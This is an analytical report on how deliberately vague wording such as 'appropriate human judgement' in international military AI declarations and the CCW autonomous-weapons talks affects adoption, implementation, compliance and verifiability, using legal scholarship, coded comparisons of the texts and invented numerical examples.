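# Deliberately vague wording in international military AI agreements and its effect on compliance

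## The agreements and what counts as deliberately vague wording

Since 2023, governments have adopted a series of international texts on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). Versions of the phrase "appropriate human judgement" recur in these texts and in related material. The Spanish Foreign Ministry, host of a 2026 summit on the subject, put "Appropriate human judgment and control" on the summit's website. In Geneva, where diplomats are working on a text about autonomous weapons, the wording under discussion in March 2026 was "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported.

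Few governments would object to the phrase "appropriate human judgement", but it is less clear what it requires of an army. Suppose one army has an operator review and approve each target a system proposes before the weapon fires. In another army, a commander approves a whole mission, defined by an area, a number of hours and a class of target such as armoured vehicles, and the system then finds and strikes targets without further approval. Both armies can describe their practice as appropriate human judgement, but a rule requiring approval of each target would forbid the second army's practice.

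Defenders of deliberately vague wording argue that without it, governments that disagree deeply would sign nothing. Critics answer that governments that sign it make no promise anyone could later hold them to. Both could be right about the same text, so whether vague wording helps governments reach agreement and how it affects their later conduct need separate evidence.

### The texts

Four of the texts are political declarations, which states publicly endorse without becoming legally bound. Three came out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, where REAIM (2023) issued a Call to Action open to companies and universities as well as states. In most of its 25 paragraphs, the signatories recognise a concern or invite further work on it. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore,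 judged the Call "framed very broadly". China was among the 57 states that endorsed it.

The second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024), which lists principles such as that humans can never transfer responsibility to machines. Sixty-one countries endorsed it, but this time China did not. The third text, Pathways to Action, came out of the 2026 summit in A Coruña and turned to practical measures such as legal reviews, testing, training and audit trails. It drew less support than the first two texts, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

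The remaining declaration is the United States' Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States surprised the organisers of the first REAIM summit by unveiling it on the last day (Javadi and Onderco, 2024, *What does global military AI governance need?*). It consists of ten measures addressed only to states, and 51 states had joined by January 2024.

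UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), affirms that international law "applies to matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. This wording does not commit states to a view on which matters those are. A second resolution, 80/58 of December 2025, set up informal exchanges among states in Geneva, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Neither resolution is binding on states.

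Work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties, could lead to binding law. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the parties took up lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in 2013. These systems identify, select and engage targets without intervention by an operator. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) negotiates the text, and in November 2026 the parties gave it two more years to write an "instrument" whose legal status they left open.

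The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice a text passes only if no party objects. In 2026, opposition from a few military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented treaty negotiations, although a campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The General Assembly decides by vote. Its First Committee approved the second military AI resolution by 166 to 5 in November 2025, despite opposition from the same two powers (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). States that dislike a political declaration stay out, and the others proceed without them.

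Under consensus, open wording may determine whether a text exists at all, whereas in a declaration it can only affect how many states join. Even then, it does not guarantee that states will join. About 30 of the governments represented in Seoul did not endorse the Blueprint, although the Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) describes the Blueprint's principles as the "lowest common denominator" among the participants.

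### Vagueness and its neighbours

People use "vague" in several senses. In the strict sense, a term is vague if it has no clear boundary, so that some cases stay undecided. Under the US-led Political Declaration, for example, states should train personnel until they "sufficiently understand" the systems they use. An operator with two years of practice clearly meets that standard and one with no training clearly doesn't, but it is unclear whether a two-day course is enough.

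An ambiguous term has two or more distinct readings, so that each party can hold a different one. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, quote a summary describing the Declaration as including "ensuring that military AI systems are auditable". That could mean auditable by a state's own staff or by outsiders. The full text specifies "their relevant defense personnel". Steene, who helped to develop the Declaration at the US Department of Defense, and Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, spell out that nobody outside a state's own defence establishment need be able to audit anything. The extra words made the commitment clearer but smaller. A text can therefore become more precise, meaning that it settles more fully what conduct it requires, permits or forbids, without becoming stricter.

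"Appropriate human judgement" is both vague and ambiguous. "Appropriate" is vague because it doesn't specify how little human involvement is too little. "Judgement" is ambiguous because it could mean judgement about a particular target or about a mission, and agreeing on the degree of involvement would not settle which is meant.

A general term can cover a great deal and still be clear. The phrase "military AI capabilities" in the Political Declaration covers weapons, intelligence analysis, recruiting and payroll, as Steene and Jenks explain, and there is little doubt that it includes a payroll program. But such a general term tends to bring in vague wording later in the sentence, because a duty that applies to both payroll software and missiles often needs a word like "appropriate".

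A hedge is a qualifier that loosens a commitment, such as "as appropriate", "where feasible" or "should". It can qualify an act that is itself perfectly clear. In the Pathways, for example, REAIM invites states to explore visits to facilities or centres of excellence "where feasible and consistent with national security". It is clear what a visit is, but because of the hedge, a state never has to admit that it failed to arrange one.

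Silence means leaving a subject out of the agreement. In the Blueprint, REAIM called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The Pathways, written for the next summit, do not mention nuclear weapons. This omission may matter more than most soft words, but a reader who searches only for soft words would miss it.

None of these properties depends on whether a text is legally binding. A political declaration can be fairly precise, and a treaty can be vague. In the Pathways, REAIM invites states to maintain audit trails and documentation across a system's life cycle, including mechanisms for incident reporting, and an inspector with access could quickly establish whether such records existed. The CCW is binding law, but its full title refers to weapons "which may be deemed to be excessively injurious" without indicating what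 counts as excessive or who decides. The detail is in its protocols on particular weapons. The distinction matters for the evidence because most texts on military AI are both non-binding and vague, so a state's failure to act on one of them could result from either property.

### Signs that the vagueness was deliberate

Diplomats use the term constructive ambiguity when negotiators deliberately choose open wording so that parties who disagree can accept the same text. The term usually covers vague as well as ambiguous wording. Showing that a phrase is an example requires evidence of how it got into the text, and three kinds of evidence are useful.

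Successive drafts are the most useful place to start, because a reader can see where somebody removed precise words, though not why. The GGE's talks are well suited to this. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists dated versions from November 2024 to September 2025 and a background paper from the chair on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

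Establishing why a text is vague requires statements by the chair or by delegates, including interpretive statements, which record how a state or the chair understands an agreed text. Occasionally the negotiators say themselves that they have left a point open. The header of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes the work as elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which shows that the participants left the legal form open on purpose.

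The commentary by Steene and Jenks is the best evidence of this kind for the Political Declaration. They explain that the drafters wrote "minimize" unintended bias because it cannot be eliminated. They defend "relevant" personnel by arguing that different people develop, deploy and use a system, and "appropriate and rigorous" testing by arguing that some failures are far more dangerous than others. The vagueness was therefore at least partly deliberate, but the purpose they give is to fit many kinds of system. It would be constructive ambiguity only if it was also meant to cover a disagreement between governments. Both purposes may have been present, since Steene and Jenks state that they wrote to promote the Declaration and so had little reason to draw attention to disagreements among its signatories.

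The strongest evidence that vague wording is deliberate is a precise proposal that some party refused, because it proves that clearer words were available. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that "elaborate" replaced "negotiate" after Russian objections in the closing hours of the CCW conference in November 2026. Løvold favours a treaty and was reporting on a closed meeting, so his account of the change in wording is more reliable than the motives he attributes to the delegations. An omission is weaker evidence than a refusal. RSIS notes that the Pathways leave out three of the five core recommendations of REAIM's own expert commission, but that alone does not establish that a government removed them.

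Vague wording also has innocent explanations, such as drafters running out of time before a summit closes. Haste may explain an occasional clumsy clause, but it is a poor explanation for a word that survives revision. REAIM's drafters had three years and two further summits in which to replace "appropriate", and they kept it. The Call to Action refers to "appropriate safeguards and human oversight", the Blueprint refers to "appropriate human involvement", and the Pathways says that the degree of human involvement "should be appropriate".

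Technical uncertainty is a more serious alternative explanation for vague wording. The signatories of the Call to Action admitted that "we do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate the implications" of military AI, so it would be odd to demand exact rules from them. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) attributes the reluctance to go beyond high-level agreement partly to technology that keeps changing and is often opaque even to its developers. It also cites non-technical reasons, including governments' secrecy about their AI capabilities and some governments' refusal to limit themselves while rivals remain free.

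If states are vague because they do not know enough about the technology, all of them should share the uncertainty, it should shrink with study, and they should welcome a precise proposal once someone works one out. If they are vague because they disagree, the states whose practice a precise proposal would restrict will resist it. The two explanations are hard to distinguish in real negotiations, since a delegation that dislikes a rule can always claim that the technology is too new for one.

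### Four outcomes

Whether open wording "works" depends on what one measures. Adoption, the easiest to count, is whether the text passed and how many states accepted it. Implementation is the national laws, policies and procedures that put a commitment into effect. Compliance is conduct that matches what the text requires, whether or not the text caused it. Verifiability is how well others could establish from evidence that a state did what it committed to do.

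The audit trails in the Pathways illustrate the difference between adoption, implementation, compliance and verifiability. A state adopts the text when it endorses it, implements the provision when its defence ministry orders units to keep the records, and complies when the units keep them. All of this can happen without being verifiable if no outsider may look at the records. Outsiders can also sometimes verify that a state has done nothing.

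*International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), a study for the Canadian think tank CIGI, offers a related scheme in which adoptability, verifiability and enforceability help an international norm to spread. It notes that verification may fail because the conduct is hard to observe, or because the conduct could be observed but no institution exists to do so. Vague wording adds a further obstacle, because an inspector with complete access to both of the armies described at the start would know what each one does and still could not report that either had breached a duty of appropriate human judgement.

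The same study describes "norm signalling", in which a state adheres to a norm for reputation or a seat in the discussion, without changing its behaviour. This carries some risk of exposure when the norm is precise, but a state may not even be in breach of a vague one. A vague agreement can therefore have full compliance without affecting what states do.

Vague wording can produce a higher compliance rate than precise wording while changing less military practice. In a hypothetical group of ten states, four approve each target and six approve only whole missions. If all ten endorse a text that calls for appropriate human judgement, all ten comply from the first day without changing anything, because both practices fit the wording. If they instead endorse a text that requires a person to approve each target, only four comply at first. If three of the other six then change their practice, compliance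 rises to seven out of ten.

The example favors the precise text, because the six might well refuse to endorse it. The four remaining endorsers would then comply perfectly with a strict rule, but they would not have changed their behavior either. A compliance rate therefore means little unless we also know what the endorsers were doing beforehand and which states did not endorse.

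## What theory predicts about vague commitments

Scholars of international law and politics were debating vague commitments long before any government drafted a text on military AI. Much of their disagreement is about who decides what the vague terms mean after negotiations end.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) compares international agreements by obligation and delegation as well as precision. Obligation is the extent to which a text legally binds states. Delegation is the extent to which states have given a third party, such as a court, authority to interpret and apply the rules and resolve disputes. The paper's examples show that each of the three properties can be high or low regardless of the others.

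| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example from Abbott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property |
| High | Low | High | Early European competition law |
| High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties |
| High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) |
| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act (1975) |
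| Low | Low | Low | Group of Seven |

The REAIM texts and the US-led Political Declaration belong in or near the bottom row. Some of their clauses are fairly precise, but none is binding and no outside body interprets them. A CCW instrument that was binding and built around "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but appointed nobody to interpret it, would belong with the 1985 ozone convention. Because it would be binding, other states could formally claim a breach, but they would still have to show what the phrase required.

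The effect of imprecise rules depends heavily on delegation. The drafters of the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, forbade firms to fix prices, a practice they could describe in advance. They added a general ban on agreements that distort competition because they could not foresee every harmful scheme. European courts and regulators then turned the general ban into a detailed body of law. Abbott and colleagues regard imprecise rules with strong delegation as a common and effective response to uncertainty.

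Most international agreements have no court to interpret them. The states a vague rule is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves, and no legislature can overturn a self-serving reading. Vague wording therefore gives each government the discretion that a court would otherwise have.

Governments seem well aware that precise wording can constrain a court. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, the United States wanted to limit the court's authority, so it asked for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense". *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precision is a sign of high legalization but may also be a sign of low delegation. A government that resists precise wording in Geneva today might well demand it if anyone proposed a tribunal.

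### The case for open wording

Exact wording is hard to negotiate because delegations need technical experts, instructions from several ministries and time to trade concessions, and one unresolved clause can delay all the others. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that states often prefer softer arrangements, which are less precise, less binding or delegate less authority, partly because these are easier to achieve. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, observe that negotiators use constructive ambiguity when they can see a problem but cannot solve it.

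This argument is most persuasive when the vague clause is one of many. If governments agree on nine clauses and disagree on the tenth, leaving the tenth vague lets them still adopt nine clear ones. The argument is less persuasive when the vague clause is central to the agreement, as human judgement over the use of force is in the autonomous weapons talks, because the clauses they can still agree on matter less.

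Vague wording can also protect a government against circumstances it cannot predict. A rule that a person must approve each target may seem like little burden now but become a serious disadvantage if an enemy attacks with hundreds of drones at once. A government that cannot tell whether this will happen may refuse the precise rule but accept "appropriate human judgement", which it can reinterpret later without withdrawing from the agreement.

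Chayes and Chayes note that precise wording also creates loopholes, because readers may infer that anything missing from a detailed list is allowed, so somebody has to keep revising the text. They contrast this with the North Atlantic Treaty, a durable agreement whose members promise in very general terms to maintain their capacity to resist armed attack. They add that a broad standard may work better than detailed rules, provided there is some confidence in those who will apply it. The allies had that confidence in one another in 1949, but the military powers negotiating over autonomous weapons mostly do not.

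Canfil (2026) suggests in *Convergent Flexibility* that part of the insurance argument rests on confusing generality with vagueness. A park that banned "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885 would have had no rule against the first cars a year later. A ban on "vehicles", a more general word, would have covered them, since nearly everyone agrees that a car is a vehicle. A ban on "unsuitable vehicles" would have been vague, and drivers and walkers would have disagreed about what it covered. Canfil's experiment with 450 law-trained participants supports the claim that general wording makes interpretations of a new technology more alike.

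A rule requiring a person to approve every attack by any weapon that selects its own targets would also cover weapons that nobody has built yet. Fear that technology will outrun the rules is therefore a reason to draft in general terms, but a much weaker reason to use a vague word like "appropriate". Vague wording protects against a different risk, because it gives a government a way out if it later finds the rule too burdensome. Governments may value that more than a rule that lasts.

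Defenders of open wording also see it as a first step. Chayes and Chayes write that states often start with light obligations and raise them as they gain experience. The 1985 ozone convention required states to do little more than cooperate in research and exchange information. Two years later, as scientists came to agree on the damage done by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the parties negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which provided for a 50 per cent reduction in CFCs.

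Courts face a version of the same choice. Staton and Vanberg (2008), in *The Value of Vagueness*, try to explain why judges keep writing vague opinions even though officials are less likely to implement them than clear ones. Part of their explanation is that a judge who is unsure which policy will work can delegate the details to officials who know more. Judges also have to worry about defiance, because they depend on other branches of government to carry out their rulings. If officials ignore a clear order, everyone can see it and the court looks weak. A vague order makes defiance harder to see, but it also reduces the pressure to comply.

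The parallel with international agreements is imperfect because states write their own commitments, whereas a court writes orders for others to follow. But states may have an even stronger wish to hide defiance. Vague wording makes a breach by an important endorser harder to see, which spares both the endorser and the declaration's organisers embarrassment.

### The case against open wording

International law has few means of coercion, so it depends on states complying voluntarily. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, Franck argues that states are more inclined to comply with a rule they regard as legitimate, and that one source of legitimacy is determinacy, a text's ability to convey a clear message. When a rule is determinate, states know what it requires and have trouble excusing a failure to comply. Few governments want to be seen breaking an accepted rule, so a government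 that wants to escape one will often try to interpret it permissively instead, which vague wording makes easy.

Franck's main example is the boundary of the continental shelf, the seabed whose resources a coastal state may claim. The 1958 convention placed the boundary at a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that as far as states could exploit the resources. Better drilling equipment would move the boundary outwards, and Franck concludes that the parties had in a sense established no rule at all. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea replaced the formula with distances and measurements, including the thickness of sedimentary rocks.

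Franck concedes that the 1958 wording could adapt to new technology. The history also gives some support to the view that vague texts are a first step, since a precise rule followed the vague one, although it took 24 years.

Franck uses a lawsuit to illustrate how clear wording can encourage compliance. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, partly over the mining of its harbours. The United States had reserved the right to keep any matter it determined to be domestic out of the court, and it could have ended the case by declaring this one domestic. Its lawyers chose other objections, which the court rejected, and the United States lost. According to Franck, no lawyer wanted to tell fifteen judges that attacks on another country's harbours were a domestic matter.

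The word "domestic" limited what American lawyers were willing to argue, but not what American forces did, since the mining had already happened. "Appropriate human judgement" would not limit even the lawyers' arguments, because it is hard to think of a practice involving some human decision that a competent lawyer would be ashamed to call appropriate.

A vague rule can be stricter in practice than a clear one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A speed limit of 55 would not slow them, but a sign telling them to drive slowly would bring them down to 40 if they took "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed. The vague rule works because the drivers agree on what it means and act on it. Armies that already disagree about what human judgement involves do not start with that shared understanding.

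Vague terms can also cause disputes between states that intend to comply. Chayes and Chayes think states rarely violate treaties deliberately. They attribute many apparent breaches to limited capacity, the time that social and economic change takes, and ambiguity, a term they also use for vague language. When a text leaves a wide range of conduct undecided, two governments can each follow honest legal advice and still accuse each other of violations.

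Their examples include deliberate probing of a rule's limits as well as honest disagreement. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted certain large radars to "the periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was arguable whether this complied. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this contributed to the Soviet decision to build another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

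Chayes and Chayes recommend patience in such cases. They say that where no judge can decide the question, argument between the parties is an important way to clarify the rule. They belong to what critics call the managerial school, which holds that states generally want to comply and that the best remedies for a lapse are consultation, technical help, better procedures for disputes and more openness. But the radars also suggest that argument clarifies a vague rule only if someone starts it, and that if a state stays silent, the other side may change what the rule allows in practice.

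### High compliance with shallow commitments

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply and that punishment is rare, but doubt that this shows punishment to be unimportant. States choose their treaties, so a good compliance record may only mean that they have avoided difficult commitments. The paper illustrates this with an imagined school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because orchestras in her district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a neighbouring district. The orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

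They measure an agreement's difficulty by its depth of cooperation, meaning how much states must change their conduct compared with how they would act if there were no agreement. They argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, and they use a model of two countries that would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent without a treaty. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other cuts. The threat of retaliation, in which the other country raises its own tariff for some number of periods, deters cheating.

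In the model, sustaining a 5 per cent cut requires the threat of a punishment lasting two periods. Deeper cuts require longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

Downs and colleagues focus more on enforcement than on wording, but their model implies that vague wording should limit how deep an agreement can go, even among members willing to punish cheating. Retaliation deters cheating only if the parties can recognise it. If one government believes it is complying and another believes the first is cheating, either nobody retaliates or the others punish a state that meant to cooperate.

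They also dispute that unclear language explains most violations. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which caused problems. But the treaty also set a clear maximum of 33,000 tons for battle cruisers converted into aircraft carriers, and two American carriers were closer to 36,000. Precise wording alone did not stop states from exceeding the limits, although it does let later readers tell that they did.

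Chayes and Chayes's *On Compliance*, published three years before this objection, offers a possible reply. A loose agreement may lead states to take a problem more seriously, as in the ozone case. Downs and colleagues find the Montreal Protocol an unconvincing example because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before its ratification. They prefer the example of trade, where governments strengthened the WTO's procedures for punishing violations as the rules became more demanding. On this evidence, vague agreements can lead to deeper ones, but states may have to add enforcement as they make that change.

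Another reply is that many agreements offer little temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if such agreements dominate international regulation. Military AI probably presents both weak and strong temptations. Every government has its own reasons to test a system before relying on it, so a commitment to testing may need little enforcement. A limit on how quickly weapons may act without human approval would need more, because a state that observed the limit while its enemy ignored it could lose a battle.

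Compliance rates cannot settle this argument, because both accounts predict that they will be high. The accounts differ on whether loose agreements can become demanding without stronger enforcement. The choice of wording should depend on how likely a vague text is to become clearer at all.

### A worked example with five states

An invented example shows how much depends on that likelihood. Suppose a score measures how much restraint a state shows in its military use of AI. Five states currently score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the highest scores they would accept are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, respectively. Negotiators can offer them either a vague rule or a precise rule that requires a score of at least 5.

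| State | Restraint now | Most it would accept | Added by a precise rule at 5 | Added by a vague rule if the parties later clarify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | Stays out | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | Stays out | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 3 | 5 |

Three of the five states accept the precise rule, which adds 3 units of restraint in total. All five accept the vague rule, but it adds nothing at first because each state can claim that its present practice already complies. If the parties later clarify the vague rule so that every state's restraint rises by 1 unit, it adds 5 units. With a probability *p* of such clarification, the expected gain is 5*p*, so the vague rule is the better choice here only if *p* is greater than 0.6.

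The break-even point depends on which precise rule the negotiators would otherwise have adopted. A rule at 4 would also win states C, D and E but would add only 1 unit, so the vague rule would beat it if the chance of clarification were above 20 per cent. A rule at 7 would win only D and E but would add 5 units, as much as the vague rule adds when clarification is certain. A strict agreement between two willing states can therefore add as much as a vague one among all five.

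Delay also weakens the case for vagueness. Over ten years, the precise rule at 5 provides 3 extra units a year, or 30 in all. A clarification after two years provides 5 units a year for the remaining eight, or 40 in all, so its probability would have to exceed 75 per cent for the vague rule to be better. If clarification takes more than four years, the vague rule provides less in total than the precise one, even when clarification is certain.

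The example also assumes, unrealistically, that all states are equal. If A is a great power whose restraint counts ten times as much as anyone else's, clarification is worth 14 units and the break-even point falls to about 21 per cent. If C is the great power, the precise rule is worth 21 units and the vague rule cannot match it. The better choice therefore depends largely on whether a precise rule would drive away the states whose restraint matters most.

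The example also assumes that no one cheats. If C ignores whatever it accepts, the precise rule adds 1 unit and clarification adds 4, so the break-even point drops to 25 per cent. Real governments also tend to restrain themselves only if their rivals do. If C refuses the precise rule because A has stayed out, the rule again adds only 1 unit, which makes vagueness look even better.

The most serious omission is an explanation of why clarification happens. Raising each state by 1 keeps all five within their limits, so they would have accepted that change at the outset. If they could not agree on it then, something has to change before they can agree later. They may learn more about the technology, a new government may take office, or a body may gain the authority to say what the text requires. A vague text does not cause any of these by itself, though it may keep the states meeting in the meantime.

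### Predictions that evidence can test

These theories lead to several predictions that evidence could contradict:

- Vague texts attract more adherents than precise texts on the same subject. Both sides expect this. The evidence would count against it if states stayed out of vague texts just as often, or if the ones that joined would have accepted precise wording anyway.
- States change their conduct less after accepting a vague text. This follows from Franck's argument about determinacy and from the point about retaliation. Testing it requires a record of what states did before they joined.
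- Vague texts produce more disputes about meaning. Canfil's theory limits this to vague wording and predicts fewer disputes where wording is general but clear. With a political declaration the disagreement may show up only as incompatible interpretive statements, since a text that hardly anyone can breach gives endorsers little cause to accuse one another. An absence of accusations would not show that they agree.
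- Vague texts work better where a body exists to interpret them. Human rights treaties allow a test, because some of them combine open terms with courts or expert committees. The difficulty is that states choose the wording and the body together, and those that accept a strong court may be the ones that already intended to comply.

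## The wording of the declarations and who endorsed them

If vague wording attracts governments, the vaguest declarations should have the most endorsers. Testing this requires a measure of how much each text leaves undecided and a count of the states that had endorsed it by a given date.

### Six points in five commitments

The commitments that matter most for comparing the texts concern human judgement or control, legal review, testing, accountability and nuclear weapons. A fully precise clause on each would specify six things: who must act, what they must do, which systems are covered, what threshold they must meet, by when, and what evidence would show compliance. For example, a clause would specify all six if it required every defence ministry to complete a legal review of any weapon that selects its own targets before units first use it, to reject the weapon if its forces could not use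 it lawfully, and to keep the signed review on file.

The table lists the points that each declaration settles. A point counts as settled only if the wording leaves informed readers little room to disagree about it. To settle "when", a declaration must give a date or an event, such as a system's first use. In the accountability row, "who" means who must answer for a decision. The coding is original to this report, so another reader could reasonably score some cells differently.

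| Commitment | Call to Action (2023) | US-led Declaration (November 2023) | Blueprint (2024) | Pathways (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Systems | Who, systems | Systems | None |
| Legal review | No clause | Who, systems | None | What, systems |
| Testing | No clause | Who, what, systems | None | What |
| Accountability | Systems | Who, systems | Systems | Who, systems, evidence |
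| Nuclear weapons | No clause | No clause | Systems | No clause |
| Points settled | 2 of 12 | 9 of 24 | 3 of 30 | 6 of 24 |

The four texts settle 20 of the 90 points they could have settled. Eleven of those 20 concern which systems a clause covers, usually because the clause covers all military AI. No clause in the table sets a threshold or a deadline. The drafters knew how to specify timing, since in the Pathways, REAIM places training "before operational use" and risk assessments "prior to deployment", although it asks states only to "consider" the risk assessments.

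The US-led Declaration settles the most points, mainly because its measures begin with "States should". REAIM addresses its texts to companies, universities and campaign groups as well as governments, so it is often unclear who must act. The Blueprint covers all five subjects but settles very little about any of them. On testing, for example, its endorsers commit only to "further discussions" about measures that include testing protocols.

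Some of these scores depend on how strict the reader is. If existing international law counts as a threshold, the Declaration and the Pathways each gain a point for their legal review clauses.

The table omits the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI because their firmest commitments are procedural. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) reports that resolution 79/239 asked the Secretary-General to gather views and write a report, and that the Geneva exchange under resolution 80/58 was to spend three days discussing that report. The UN's disarmament office held the meeting on 15–17 June 2026. The commitment to meet specified a task, a length and a place, so anyone can check that the meeting happened, which suggests that governments can write precisely about AI when they are agreeing only on procedure.

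Published assessments mostly agree that the REAIM texts became more specific over time. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) called the Blueprint a step forward from the Call to Action. By the coding above, it improved mostly by covering more subjects. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) described the Pathways as "more prescriptive" than the Blueprint, which is true of legal review, testing and record-keeping but not of human judgement.

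RSIS found that the Pathways reflect a recommendation by REAIM's expert commission for national policies that "guarantee human responsibility", and cited five paragraphs. Four of the five open with "emphasise", "promote" or "encourage", which are much weaker than "guarantee". RSIS counted them because it was checking whether the text mentions a subject, not whether it settles anything about it.

The table gives the Pathways one point for evidence, but CIGI's test of verifiability would be stricter, because under REAIM nobody outside a state has the right to see that state's audit trails.

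### Two clauses from the Pathways

The Pathways contain one of the firmest clauses in the table and one of the loosest. The firm one concerns legal reviews, in which government lawyers examine whether their forces could lawfully use a weapon:

- "Conduct legal reviews" refers to an identifiable act. In the Blueprint, REAIM had only encouraged the development of review procedures.
- "Weapons, means, and methods of warfare enabled by AI" clearly includes an autonomous drone and excludes payroll software. A program that recommends targets is a harder case, since lawyers could disagree about whether it is a means of warfare.
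- "Applicable international legal obligations" differ from state to state. Steene and Jenks explain a similar phrase in the US-led Declaration by pointing out that states have joined different treaties. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to review new weapons, so the clause adds little for them.
- "Relevant national laws and procedures" leaves the method to each government.

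The clause does not require a state to finish the review before deploying the weapon, or to show anyone the result. But an outsider could ask a government whether it had reviewed a particular weapon, and the honest answer would be yes or no.

It is much harder to think of such a question about the clause on human judgement:

- "Emphasise", its opening verb, asks for a statement. A government could comply by giving a speech.
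- "AI-enabled decision support systems" are programs that advise people, for instance by recommending targets. An autonomous weapon that strikes without further approval does more than advise, so this sentence may not cover it.
- "Support, not replace" rules out little. If an officer approves a recommended target after ten seconds, one observer can say that the program supported the officer's judgement and another that it replaced it.
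- "The nature and degree of human involvement should be appropriate" begins a new sentence, which does not specify involvement in what. It may extend to autonomous weapons, or it may continue the point about advice. The clause scores nothing in the table because of this doubt, although a more lenient reader would give it the point for systems.
- "Among other factors" introduces a list that includes the operational context, the function performed, training, fatigue, and the risks and benefits.

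The list is longer than any in the earlier REAIM texts, but it adds little precision because the factors have no weights and most of them can support opposite conclusions. Operator exhaustion, for example, is a reason to assign more staff and also a reason to automate more of the work. No court or expert committee applies the list, so it mainly gives governments more ways to justify what they already do.

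### How the United States revised its Declaration

The US-led Declaration allows a closer comparison than the three summit texts do, because its wording changed while its sponsor and subject stayed the same. The United States published the first version in February 2023. *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, listed its measures. The version that other states endorsed came out in November.

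| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with law | "Effective steps, such as legal reviews" | "Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" |
| Human judgement | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Shutting systems down | Build in the ability to disengage or deactivate them | Adopt "appropriate safeguards", with deactivation as an example |
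| National principles | "Adopt, publish, and implement" | "Adopt and implement" |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimise it | "Proactive steps" to minimise it |
| Over-trust in machines | No mention | Train personnel to reduce the risk |
| Nuclear weapons | Maintain human control | No clause |

Depp's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) attributes the vast majority of the changes to haggling over individual words. He considers every change an improvement or very minor, except the loss of the nuclear clause.

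The February 2023 version of the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy required states to ensure that personnel exercised "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase was vague, but it made human judgement a duty in its own right. The November version dropped that duty. It still requires states to train personnel so that they can make "appropriate context-informed judgments", which Steene and Jenks interpret as requiring personnel to make those judgements.

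The change to the shutdown clause weakened the declaration more. An inspector could have tested compliance with the February wording by trying to switch a system off, but under the November wording, a state whose system has no off switch can argue that it chose some other appropriate safeguard.

Some revisions added substance. The clause on over-trust is new, and Depp thinks the audit clause is stronger because developers' methods now have to be transparent as well as auditable, though only to a state's own defence personnel. The requirement to publish principles partly survives, since endorsers promise at the end of the text to release "appropriate information" about implementation.

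Endorsements rose sharply after the revision. According to Depp, no other country had publicly signed the February version. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a law journal note, recorded that no endorsing states had been announced as of October 2023. On 1 November, the US vice president announced 32 endorsing states.

This rise in endorsements is probably the best evidence in the declarations that softer wording helps adoption, but the wording may not explain all of it. The first version came as a surprise, so other governments had no time to clear it with their ministries. The United States then spent months consulting those governments, and they may have been readier to endorse a text they helped to write, whatever its wording.

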